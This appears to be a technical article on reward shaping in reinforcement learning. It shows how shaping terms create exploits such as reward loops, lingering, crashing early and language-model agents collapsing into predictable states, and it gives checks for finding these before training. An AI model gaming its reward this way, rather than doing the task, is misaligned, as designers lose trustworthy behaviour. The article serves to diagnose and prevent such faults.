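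The proofs cover simplified models of how a system decides to answer, and Che and colleagues note that an ordinary transformer does not meet all the proofs' assumptions. In their experiments on real language models, the penalty rule made models abstain within ten training updates on questions they could demonstrably still solve. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the signals from the reward and the anchor had both dropped to zero by then. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also showed the late recovery the theory predicts. By contrast, training with confidence reports raised the share of questions answered and the accuracy of both the answers and the reported confidence.

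## When does a term that looks potential-based still distort behaviour?

Potential-based shaping is safe because its rewards cancel along any path. Leaving out the discount factor breaks this cancellation, and so does giving a terminal state a nonzero potential. Even the exact form, which preserves the optimal policy, can change what an agent learns before it reaches that policy.

### Leaving out the discount factor

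The exact shaping reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A designer who thinks of shaping as payment for progress may write Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. The language-model-written rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, for example, did not enforce the discount correction. The plain difference consists of the exact form plus an extra term:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The extra term pays the agent at every step for being where the potential is high. Over a path that never ends, each later state enters the discounted sum with weight γᵗ⁻¹ when the agent arrives and −γᵗ when it leaves, so a fraction 1 − γ of its potential remains:

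Σ γᵗ [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

If the episode ends, the agent never leaves the last state, so that state's potential counts in full. The hidden rewards would add up to the same amount if the agent stayed there for ever.

Suppose each cell's potential in the six-cell corridor is its number, and the agent may also stand still. Entering the goal from cell 4 earns 1 + Φ(goal) − 4. Standing still earns nothing under the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The table uses γ = 0.99.

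| Shaping reward | Potential of the goal | Enter now | Stand still for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain difference | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain difference | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain difference | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Exact form | 0 | −3 | −4 |

With a goal potential of 0, the best policy under the plain difference is to walk to cell 4 and stay there. In general, waiting beside the goal gives a higher return than entering it if the potential there exceeds the goal's potential by more than the goal reward. The discount factor does not affect this threshold, because a higher γ makes the hidden reward at each step smaller but gives more weight to later steps.

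The exact form requires a potential of zero at the goal. A designer who follows that rule but forgets γ therefore does worse here than one who forgets both the rule and γ.

If the shaping term leaves out the discount factor γ, negative potentials add a penalty for being far from the goal, which can make ending the episode early attractive. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left, and a pit with zero potential sits next to cell 0, five steps from the goal. Falling into the pit earns 5 at once. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal earns 4.10 for progress and 0.66 for arriving, or about 4.75 in total, so the agent does better by falling in. Under the exact form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), both routes earn 5 in discounted shaping reward, and the reward for arriving makes walking to the goal the better choice.

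The distortion is often too small to matter. Singh and Singh's repaired object localiser used the plain change in overlap with γ = 0.99. Overlap never exceeds 1, so the hidden reward was at most 0.01 per step, less than the step penalty of 0.05. But a designer has to check this for each task, because according to Grześ, the safety of the plain difference depends on the environment's transition probabilities.

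The same kind of error occurs if the shaping code and the learning algorithm use different discount factors. With 0.99 in the shaping code and 0.999 in the algorithm, the agent loses an extra 0.009Φ(s′) at every step.

### A potential left over at the end

Even with the right γ, the exact form leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the return of an N-step episode. Grześ illustrates the danger with two exits, each one step from a state with zero potential. The first has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10.

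With γ = 0.9, the agent earns 900 for taking the worthless exit and 100 + 9 = 109 for taking the good one. It prefers the worthless exit for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10. If both exits have zero potential, the agent earns the correct returns, 0 and 100.

Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem back a step. Suppose each exit has a cell in front of it with the same potential as before. Stepping into the first of these cells earns a shaping reward of 900, and no later reward cancels it. If the exit has zero potential and the final step is shaped too, that step gives a shaping reward of −1,000, which discounts to −900 and cancels the gain exactly.

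Giving all exits the same non-zero potential is safe only if rewards are not discounted and every episode reaches an exit. Suppose one goal is worth 1 and is 5 steps away, and another is worth 1.5 and is 20 steps away. With γ = 0.99, their base returns are 0.96 and 1.24, so the agent should choose the distant goal. A potential of 5 at both goals adds 4.75 to the near goal's return and 4.09 to the distant goal's, so the agent chooses the near one instead.

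### What should happen at a time limit?

A time limit can also end an episode in a state with non-zero potential. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this biases the return, because the final state depends on the policy.

In the corridor, even the exact form can make waiting better than entering the goal if the episode has a time limit. With a potential of 4 in cell 4 and 0 at the goal, γ = 0.99 and 20 steps left, an agent in cell 4 earns −3 by entering the goal. Waiting there until time runs out earns −4 + 0.99²⁰ × 4 ≈ −0.73, because the episode stops before the agent has to lose the potential of cell 4. Waiting is better whenever fewer than about 138 steps are left. With 324 steps left, waiting earns −3.85, so entering is better.

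Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* applies the same rule to episodes of varying length.

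Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the usual potential at the time limit. This is also correct if the limit exists only to make training convenient and the algorithm adds an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. With exact shaping, that estimate should already include −Φ for the last state, which cancels the leftover potential. Also setting the potential to zero would introduce an error in the opposite direction.

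The choice could make little difference in their study, because the leftover potential is at most 0.99³²⁴ ≈ 0.04 times the largest potential. With γ = 0.999, the same 324-step limit would leave up to 0.72 times the largest potential.

### The same best policy, but more deaths

Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at the goal and in the lava, as the theorem requires. All other potentials were negative, so stepping into lava always earned a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s).

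Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava there gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal gives about 0.12. An agent that steps into lava receives at once all the shaping reward it would otherwise have collected on the rest of the walk. Over a whole episode, an agent that dies and an agent that reaches the goal receive the same discounted shaping reward of 1, so the base reward makes reaching the goal the better choice. But an untrained agent has not yet learned to expect the later rewards, so the immediate 0.5 may look better.

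The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps, for agents that saw 7×7 or 5×5 cells.

| Shaping reward | Seven by seven | Five by five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Exact, shortest safe path | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Exact, straight-line distance | 53.3% | 58.2% |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that deaths would increase because the potential is zero in the lava. This cannot fully explain the results, because both potentials reward dying by similar amounts, yet with the larger view deaths rose by 6 percentage points under the shortest-path potential and by 31 under the straight-line one. Much of the difference is probably because the straight line often leads across the lava. The comparison of death rates was exploratory, not pre-registered.

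When Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 in the cells next to the lava, 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. The agent loses reward when it approaches the lava but gets it back when it steps in, because the potential there is zero. The penalty also applies to the only gap in the strip, which every successful agent has to pass through.

With the smaller view, agents with the shortest-path potential died more than twice as often early in training as those with the base reward alone, but they ended with a success rate of 89% instead of 71%. The higher success rate may be worth the extra deaths in simulation, but when a robot learns on real hardware, each death could break the machine.

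### Why did some agents loop and never learn?

Three agents never learned the wall world under the exact shortest-path potential. They looped in every test episode when they always took the highest-rated action.

One suspect is the small bonus that the exact form pays at every step when the potential is negative, even for standing still. It is the second part of this split:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

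The bonus can add up to about 3.2 over 324 steps if the agent stays as far from the goal as it started, but only to about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. In the failed runs, the agent collected a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that ran out of time and 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes where it reached the goal. These sums are undiscounted. With discounting, reaching the goal is better, but PPO learns from short stretches of experience and from rewards rescaled by the software.

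The bonus can even give the reward for a single step the wrong sign. Suppose a robot is 100 metres from its target, the potential is minus the distance, and γ is 0.99. Moving 0.1 metres closer earns a shaping reward of 1.10, but moving 0.1 metres away still earns 0.90. Bahrpeyma similarly notes that individual steps in a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, although looping cannot raise the total return.

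A designer can change this per-step bonus by adding a constant to the potential everywhere except in terminal states. If every episode ends in a terminal state, this changes all their discounted totals by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Learning can still change a great deal. Müller and Kudenko show that on the first visit, Q-learning raises its estimate for an action only if

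shaped reward > (1 − γ) × initial estimate

One test used a 25-by-25 grid with an ideal potential, under which the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less. Agents whose value estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Shifting the potential by a constant can correct this mismatch, but the potential must stay at zero in terminal states, so the shift also adds a reward or penalty for ending the episode.

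When Khabibullaev and Dandekar turned the bonus into a cost by adding 1 to the shortest-path potential, two of ten runs still failed. Agents looped in 47% of test episodes on average, compared with 41% before the shift. In the runs that learned, agents now received less shaping reward in episodes that timed out than in successful ones, so the shift had reversed the incentive as intended.

However, the shift also made the goal less attractive to an agent early in training. The start is 12 moves from the goal, so the final step now had a shaping penalty of 11/12, or about 0.92. An agent that first reached the goal by chance after 100 steps would have received a base reward of 0.72, for a net reward of −0.20. Entering the goal was still the best choice, because staying outside would have led to a lower total reward, but the agent had not yet learned this. At 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs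 had a success rate below 5%, compared with three before the shift.

The test therefore shows that removing the bonus is not enough to prevent the failures, but the bonus may still have contributed to the original three. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes but did not test them. The reward rescaling may have given the shaping too much or too little weight. Or the part of the network that predicts future reward may have been inaccurate, because the shaping reward depends on the agent's position on the map, which a memoryless agent with a small view often cannot determine.

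### A small total that training made large

Language-model agents add another complication, because many of their training methods subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's spread. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, added a reward for predicting the next observation, equal to 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. When these changes are summed over an episode, the intermediate accuracies cancel, so the reward adds at most 0.1 to an episode in which success is worth 10.

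On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, every run collapsed when it kept both this reward and the usual division by the spread. Prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success approached zero, because the agents settled into situations they could predict perfectly.

The reward only resembled potential-based shaping. Its "potential" scored the agent's own predictions, so it was not a fixed function of the state and the theorem did not apply. The division by the spread then removed the protection of the small coefficient. If all attempts in a group fail and differ only in their accumulated shaping reward λsᵢ, the score of attempt i becomes

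(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

where s̄ and σ are the average and spread of s. The coefficient λ cancels. Wang tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents without the prediction reward.

### Giving up invariance on purpose

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) also rewards changes in a potential, but deliberately keeps the leftover at the end. Its agents work on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a retail database from six months of messy files. A program generates the correct result of each stage before it creates the task, so it can grade the agent's files after every turn with a potential from 0 to 1. A stage can score no higher than the lowest-scoring stage it depends on, so a correct summary of a wrong table scores 0.

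An attempt passes if the agent submits its work and a strict checker accepts it. The total reward is

R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final files)

The second term is 0.25 times the sum of all changes in potential. Training uses no discounting, so there is no hidden reward for lingering.

Hu and colleagues keep the final potential because most early attempts fail. An untrained model with 27 billion parameters passed about 3% of attempts. If every task had that success rate, about 48% of groups of 24 attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from those groups with the pass reward alone. In one probe, all 192 attempts failed, but in each of the 24 groups some attempts made more progress than others.

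If the final potential were zero, every failed attempt would again have the same total reward. Individual turns could still receive different scores, because Hu and colleagues score each turn by the sum of the rewards still to come. But in a failed attempt that sum would depend only on the files before the turn, not on what the agent did next, so it would not help the agent choose an action. Their reason for keeping the final potential therefore holds.

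The reward keeps some useful properties of potential-based shaping. Undoing and redoing work earns nothing, and two routes to the same files earn the same shaping reward. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so no failed attempt can outscore a successful one. Hu and colleagues also required that 14 ways of cheating, such as empty output and copied input, score zero.

However, the reward no longer ranks policies by how often they pass. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failed attempts are 90% complete on average. Another passes 20% of the time, but its failed attempts are only 10% complete on average. The first earns an average of 0.125 + 0.2025 ≈ 0.33 and the second earns 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27, so training would favour the first policy even though it passes half as often.

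Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That limit offers little protection when the untrained model passes 3% of attempts. An agent that has done 90% of the work could earn 0.225 by stopping. If a risky last step completes the task with probability p and otherwise destroys all the work, its expected reward is 1.25p, so taking it increases the agent's expected reward only if p is above 18%. In most of these tasks, an agent can finish without risking its earlier work, so rewarding progress also encourages completion.

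Hu and colleagues discuss Wang's result and argue that their reward is safe because the potential measures true progress. This is a better argument than pointing to the small coefficient, since among failed attempts the potential is all that training can reward. They also describe subtracting the group average without dividing by the spread, in which case the 0.25 does not cancel.

The experiments support the method more strongly at one model size than at the other. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter model on 18 computing and mathematics tasks, with five attempts at each.

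| Training reward | Average graded score | Attempts fully solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 0.25 | 6% |
| Pass reward only | 0.25 | 6% |
| Pass reward and changes in potential | 0.29 | 7% |
| Pass reward and the potential itself at every turn | 0.29 | 6% |

Like the shaping reward, the graded score gives credit for partial work, so its rise does not show that agents finish more tasks. The difference between 6% and 7% is about one attempt in 90. Giving the potential itself as reward at every turn produced the same average score, but attempts became longer and more of them ran out of room before the agent submitted anything.

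The 27-billion-parameter model provides stronger evidence. Its share of fully solved attempts rose from 12% to 16% on the same tasks, and from 9% to 14% and 4% to 10% on two harder sets. Pursuing partial progress evidently did not stop it from finishing tasks. Hu and colleagues report that the advantage over the pass reward alone was even larger at this size. They never tuned the weight of 0.25, so a different weight might have led it to finish more.

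*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, but adds a separate procedure to recover the optimal policy for the base reward. Hu and colleagues have no such step, so their final model is still trained to value unfinished work.

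## How can a reward function be checked for exploits before training?

A designer could have found many of the failures in the earlier sections with arithmetic before training. This check has five steps, and the last two need an environment small enough for a computer to list every state.

1. Write the base reward R and the shaping reward F as separate formulas, along with the discount factor and everything that ends an episode.
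2. List some reference behaviours: staying idle, looping, failing early, finishing slowly and finishing well. Rank them from best to worst before calculating anything.
3. Calculate the return of each behaviour under R + F, and compare the resulting order with the intended one.
4. Search the environment for positive reward cycles.
5. Find the best policy for R alone and the best policy for R + F, and compare how much base reward each one earns.

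### A robot, a parcel and a stairwell

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from a shelf to a desk. Its corridor has five cells, with a stairwell in cell 0, the shelf in cell 1 and the desk in cell 4. The robot starts in cell 2. At each step it can move left, move right or wait, and at the shelf it can also lift the parcel or put it back. An episode ends when the robot reaches the desk with the parcel or falls down the stairs. There is no time limit, and γ is 0.99.

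The base reward is 1 for a delivery and −1 for a fall. To help the robot learn, the designer adds 0.2 for lifting the parcel and subtracts 0.05 at every step. The designer prefers a prompt delivery to a late one, a late delivery to none, and no delivery to a fall.

| Behaviour | Base return | Shaped return, step cost 0.05 | Step cost 0.005 | Step cost 0.005, and −0.2 for putting the parcel back |
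| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver at once | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Wait 20 steps, then deliver | 0.79 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | −5.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Pace between cells 2 and 3 for ever | 0 | −5.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Walk into the stairwell | −0.99 | −1.09 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Lift the parcel and put it back for ever | 0 | 4.95 | 9.45 | −0.40 |

Suppose the designer thinks of the first five behaviours but not the sixth. With the original step penalty, delivering earns the most of the five, but falling down the stairs earns more than waiting, which the designer doesn't want. A robot that hasn't learned to deliver would therefore do better to fall. Waiting earns more than falling only if the step penalty is below about 0.010, so the designer lowers it to 0.005. This puts all five behaviours in the intended order.

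A search for cycles finds exploits that the list left out. A state is a cell plus whether the robot is holding the parcel, which gives seven states in which the episode continues and two in which it ends. For each state, the computer records the largest total reward of any path that starts there, first for paths of one step, then for paths of up to two steps, and so on. If no loop has a positive total, the best path never needs to visit a state twice, so with nine states the totals stop rising after eight steps. If a total still rises at the ninth step, the environment contains a positive reward cycle. This is the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm with the signs reversed. In the example, the totals keep rising because lifting the parcel and putting it back earns 0.2 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.19 per lap.

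This search ignores discounting, so it can raise false alarms, for example about the small per-step bonus in exact potential-based shaping with negative potentials. It can also miss a loop whose rewards and penalties cancel exactly but which has a positive discounted return because the rewards come first.

The fifth step settles such cases by using value iteration to find the best policy for R and for R + F. Value iteration starts by giving every state a value of 0. It then repeatedly updates each state's value to the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action offers. Once the values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one with the highest sum. For R alone, the best policy delivers the parcel and earns a base return of 0.96. For R + F, with the lower step cost, the best policy is a shaping exploit that endlessly lifts the parcel and puts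 it back, for a shaped return of 9.45 and a base return of 0. If several policies tie for the highest shaped return, the designer should look at the one with the lowest base return, since training could produce it.

A penalty of 0.2 for putting the parcel back makes each lap lose reward, so the best policy for R + F is again to deliver the parcel. The designer has to repeat all the steps of the check after such a repair, because a repair can create another problem. For example, a penalty above 0.1 per step would also have stopped the loop, but it would again have made falling better than waiting.

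### What the procedure misses

The fifth step won't detect an error in R, because the best policies for R and R + F could match and both be useless. The procedure can also miss learning traps, because value iteration finds the best policy, which training may not reach.

Many environments are too large for the last two steps. A nine-by-nine grid in which the agent can face four ways has only 324 combinations of position and direction. A robot arm with seven joints has 100 trillion positions if the designer rounds each joint to one of 100 angles, even without counting speeds. The designer can check a smaller copy, but the result may not hold for the full environment. In the corridor example, the same bonus formula can be safe when the goal is 100 steps away and harmful when it is 10 steps away.

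In a random environment, the same behaviour can end in different ways, so the designer has to average the return over the possible outcomes. The agent may also need luck to complete a cycle that is possible. Value iteration handles both problems if the designer knows the probabilities, but designers rarely know them outside a simple simulation.

Developers of language-model agents have started to use other agents to search for exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that do this in repeated rounds before training, after which the developers repair the environments. The developers still check for new shortcuts throughout training, because the model may find some that the first search missed. *CUA-Gym* (2026) scans the reward code and rejects code with known faults, such as giving points for a file without checking its contents. Both methods also look for faults in the base reward.

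### Would the car rather crash than stay parked?

The first three steps don't require a list of states. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) applied similar checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from those papers' authors. The first version, released in April 2021, had the same counts, so the results describe practice up to about that time.

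Knox and colleagues first looked for unsafe shaping, meaning rewards for how to drive that came with no argument for their safety. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, for example to keep the car in the centre of its lane or to discourage lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

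The next check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. In his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this kind of comparison the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward.

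The table gives the undiscounted returns for four of the rewards. The last column is the success rate above which driving has a higher expected return than staying parked.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Driving pays if success exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving 1 km in a simulated town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 0% |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 0% |
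| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 83% |
| Driving through a crowd | about −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 96% |

The first reward gives 1 for every metre of progress, so a car that crashes halfway has already earned 500. It also gains 3 for speeding up and loses about 2 in the crash. The crash penalty would have to be about 500 larger for staying parked to score higher. This is the same problem as a potential left over at the end of an episode, because the car keeps its progress reward after the crash. But the designer can't fix it by subtracting the progress reward at every ending, because there is no separate reward for arriving. The progress term serves as both R and F, which the first step of the procedure is meant to prevent.

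Crashing earns a higher return than parking, so even a car that crashes on every trip does better by setting off than by staying parked. A trained car won't necessarily crash, though, because arriving earns twice as much.

### How safe does a car have to be before driving pays?

The success rate in the last column is the reward's indifference point. At that rate p, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

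G(park) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This is the act-or-idle comparison from the section on penalties, with a penalty for idling. For the intersection, it gives p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83, or about five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving has a higher expected reward than idling for any car that travels more than about 0.11 km per collision. The threshold is about 1.02 km for the strictest of the nine rewards, the one for driving through a crowd.

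Knox and colleagues compared these distances with American accident statistics and found that none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. They roughly estimated that even the strictest reward would favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as such a teenager. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The results also depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gap is much too large for these to explain.

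The indifference point also depends on the time limit. The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, and the calculation assumes that a parked car waits for 20 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds, the required success rate falls from 83% to 65%. If the car had to wait longer than 202 seconds, crashing would earn more than staying parked, so a reward that passes the crash test in a short episode can fail it in a longer one.

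Matching the drunk teenager's record of roughly 2,000 km per collision would require a penalty of about 180,000 for an intersection crash, instead of 10. An agent that starts learning with that penalty would probably fall into the learning trap of staying parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection but argue that the true reward should still have the right risk tolerance, and that the designer should help the agent learn in other ways.

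Later reviews have not repeated these calculations, so they don't show whether such errors have become rarer. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving rewards still added up separate terms. Many measured progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car could earn reward while driving away from its destination. The only validation framework they found was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues, and they considered ruling out every undesired incentive by hand impractical in a task as complex as driving.

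*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual sum of many reward terms with a reward based mainly on how much of the route the car completes. Violations either end the episode or reduce the reward for progress. Cars trained this way did much better than those trained with more complex rewards. Ending the episode does not by itself remove the reward already earned for progress, so a designer who copies this idea should still check whether driving and then crashing earns more total reward than staying parked.

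### Turning the comparison into a score

With more than a handful of reference behaviours, a designer may want a number that shows how well two rankings agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares every pair of behaviours that a person has ranked. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the score is

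(P − Q) / (P + Q)

A reward function can be checked by comparing how it ranks outcomes with how people rank them. The agreement is scored from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The score is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rather leave such a car parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward has one pair in the wrong order, so it scores (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

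Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if all the behaviours start from the same state and continue forever. The score also gives every pair of behaviours equal weight. In the parcel example, the first reward ranked falling above waiting. Without pacing and the loop at the shelf, it also scores 0.67, although delivering is still the best of the four remaining behaviours. A reward that swapped the top two behaviours would score the same, and its best policy could be wrong. The designer should therefore check which pairs disagree.

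Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. The practitioners chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. Scores from 12 varied behaviours closely tracked those from 1,200, so a short list was enough in this environment.

The score also helped with a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 other practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. They worked from 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and they could not train an agent while choosing the weights. All of them saw the return that their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the score. Agents later trained with these rewards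 landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners had seen the score and 20% when they had not (p = 0.042). The groups were very small, and people with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

A larger environment may need many more comparisons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which covers a realistic racing game, it took about 100 comparisons before the score was clearly better than guessing at predicting which trained agents a judge would prefer.

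### What happens when experts tune rewards by watching agents?

Most designers don't check a reward function for exploits before training. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning design a reward for a small grid world.

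The world has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and has to return to the water to drink. Its task is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

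A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough, because all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues solved for the best policy under the simple reward and under each participant's reward, as in the fifth step of the procedure. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants' rewards led to the same performance as the simple one, but only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners.

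One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the numbers look sensible, because the agent can collect 0.3 on most steps without ever eating. A long walk to the food makes staying more attractive. In the smaller version of the world, the agent gets from the water to the food without becoming thirsty about 73% of the time in the easiest layout and 39% in the hardest.

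Most participants (83%) chose reward values by asking how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Calculating the returns of reference behaviours corrects this mistake. A designer who had included "stay at the water and drink" among the reference behaviours would have seen its total reward before training.

Trial and error also led participants to discard good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that, with a common algorithm, kept the agent free of hunger for about 28 steps per episode during training, and submitted one that did so for only 0.2 steps with the same algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but their test was lenient, because a difference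 of four steps per episode with any one of the algorithms was enough.

Their computer experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did during training. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. A new discount factor can also change which policy is best, so that comparison does not isolate the effect on learning. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each experience changes the agent's estimates, does not affect which policy is best, but changing it still produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.11.

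A designer who watches agents learns mainly how a reward works with one algorithm and its current settings. Watching them can reveal blatant loops, and Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had already removed such loops from the driving rewards they reviewed. They consider it acceptable to tune a shaping reward this way, as long as the designer defines it separately from the true reward and doesn't adjust the true reward to make learning easier. Booth and colleagues' results suggest also testing each new version in the hardest layout and with a second algorithm. The designer should judge the agents by base reward and repeat the calculations whenever a weight changes.

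## How can one tell whether the shaping term or the base objective is at fault?

Watching an agent misbehave rarely reveals the cause. A robot that circles may be exploiting a shaping bonus, satisfying a badly written base reward, or repeating a habit that earns less than the task would. Longer training may help break the habit, but it makes an exploit more reliable. Removing the shaping reward won't correct a faulty base reward.

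### Scoring a corrected version of the behaviour

Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory (the record of states and actions in one episode) that contains the unwanted behaviour and changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original has a higher return than the corrected version, the reward function probably has a loophole. For example, one racing car in their review earned reward for staying near the centre of the track, and its designers reported that this kept it off the best line. They could have compared the return of a recorded lap with that of the same lap driven closer to the inside of each bend.

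The base reward alone can create a loophole, for example if it is given for reaching the desk without the parcel. The return under R + F can therefore reveal a loophole without showing which term caused it. In the first version of the paper, Knox and colleagues wrote that a loophole implies reward shaping. That claim was too strong, and they left it out of the revised version.

To find the term, the designer can score both trajectories under R alone as well as under R + F.

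| Higher return under R alone | Higher return under R + F | Likely fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected trajectory | Unwanted trajectory | Shaping reward |
| Unwanted trajectory | Unwanted trajectory | Base reward |
| Corrected trajectory | Corrected trajectory | Training |
| Unwanted trajectory | Corrected trajectory | Base reward, hidden by the shaping |

A simpler version of this table comes from helicopter control. Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* considers a controller that an algorithm trains in a simulator to minimize a cost, such as the squared distance from the desired position. If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly in reality, the simulator is wrong. Otherwise, the designer compares its cost with that of a human pilot who flies better. If the pilot's cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimize the cost. If it isn't, the cost function is wrong.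 The comparison can't go further with a single cost function, but a designer who has kept R and F separate can also tell which of them to change.

### One grid, four failures

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid five cells wide and three cells high. It has to take a sample to a bench in the bottom right corner. The sample lies in the middle of the top row, and the robot picks it up by entering that cell. To lead the robot there, the designer puts a marker in the cell to the left of the sample and gives the robot a bonus every time it enters the marked cell. The episode ends at the bench, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

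In the corrected trajectory, the robot always passes the marker on step 3, picks up the sample on step 4 and reaches the bench on step 8. The table compares this trajectory's return with that of the unwanted behaviour for two versions of the base reward and two sizes of bonus.

| Base reward of 1 for | Marker bonus | Unwanted behaviour | R: unwanted / corrected | R + F: unwanted / corrected | Diagnosis |
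| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arriving with the sample | 0.1 | Steps on and off the marker for ever | 0 / 0.93 | 4.93 / 1.03 | Shaping reward |
| Arriving with the sample | 0.01 | Steps on and off the marker for ever | 0 / 0.93 | 0.49 / 0.94 | Training |
| Arriving at all | 0.01 | Walks straight to the bench | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | Base reward |
| Arriving at all | 0.1 | Steps on and off the marker for ever | 0 / 0.93 | 4.93 / 1.03 | Shaping reward |

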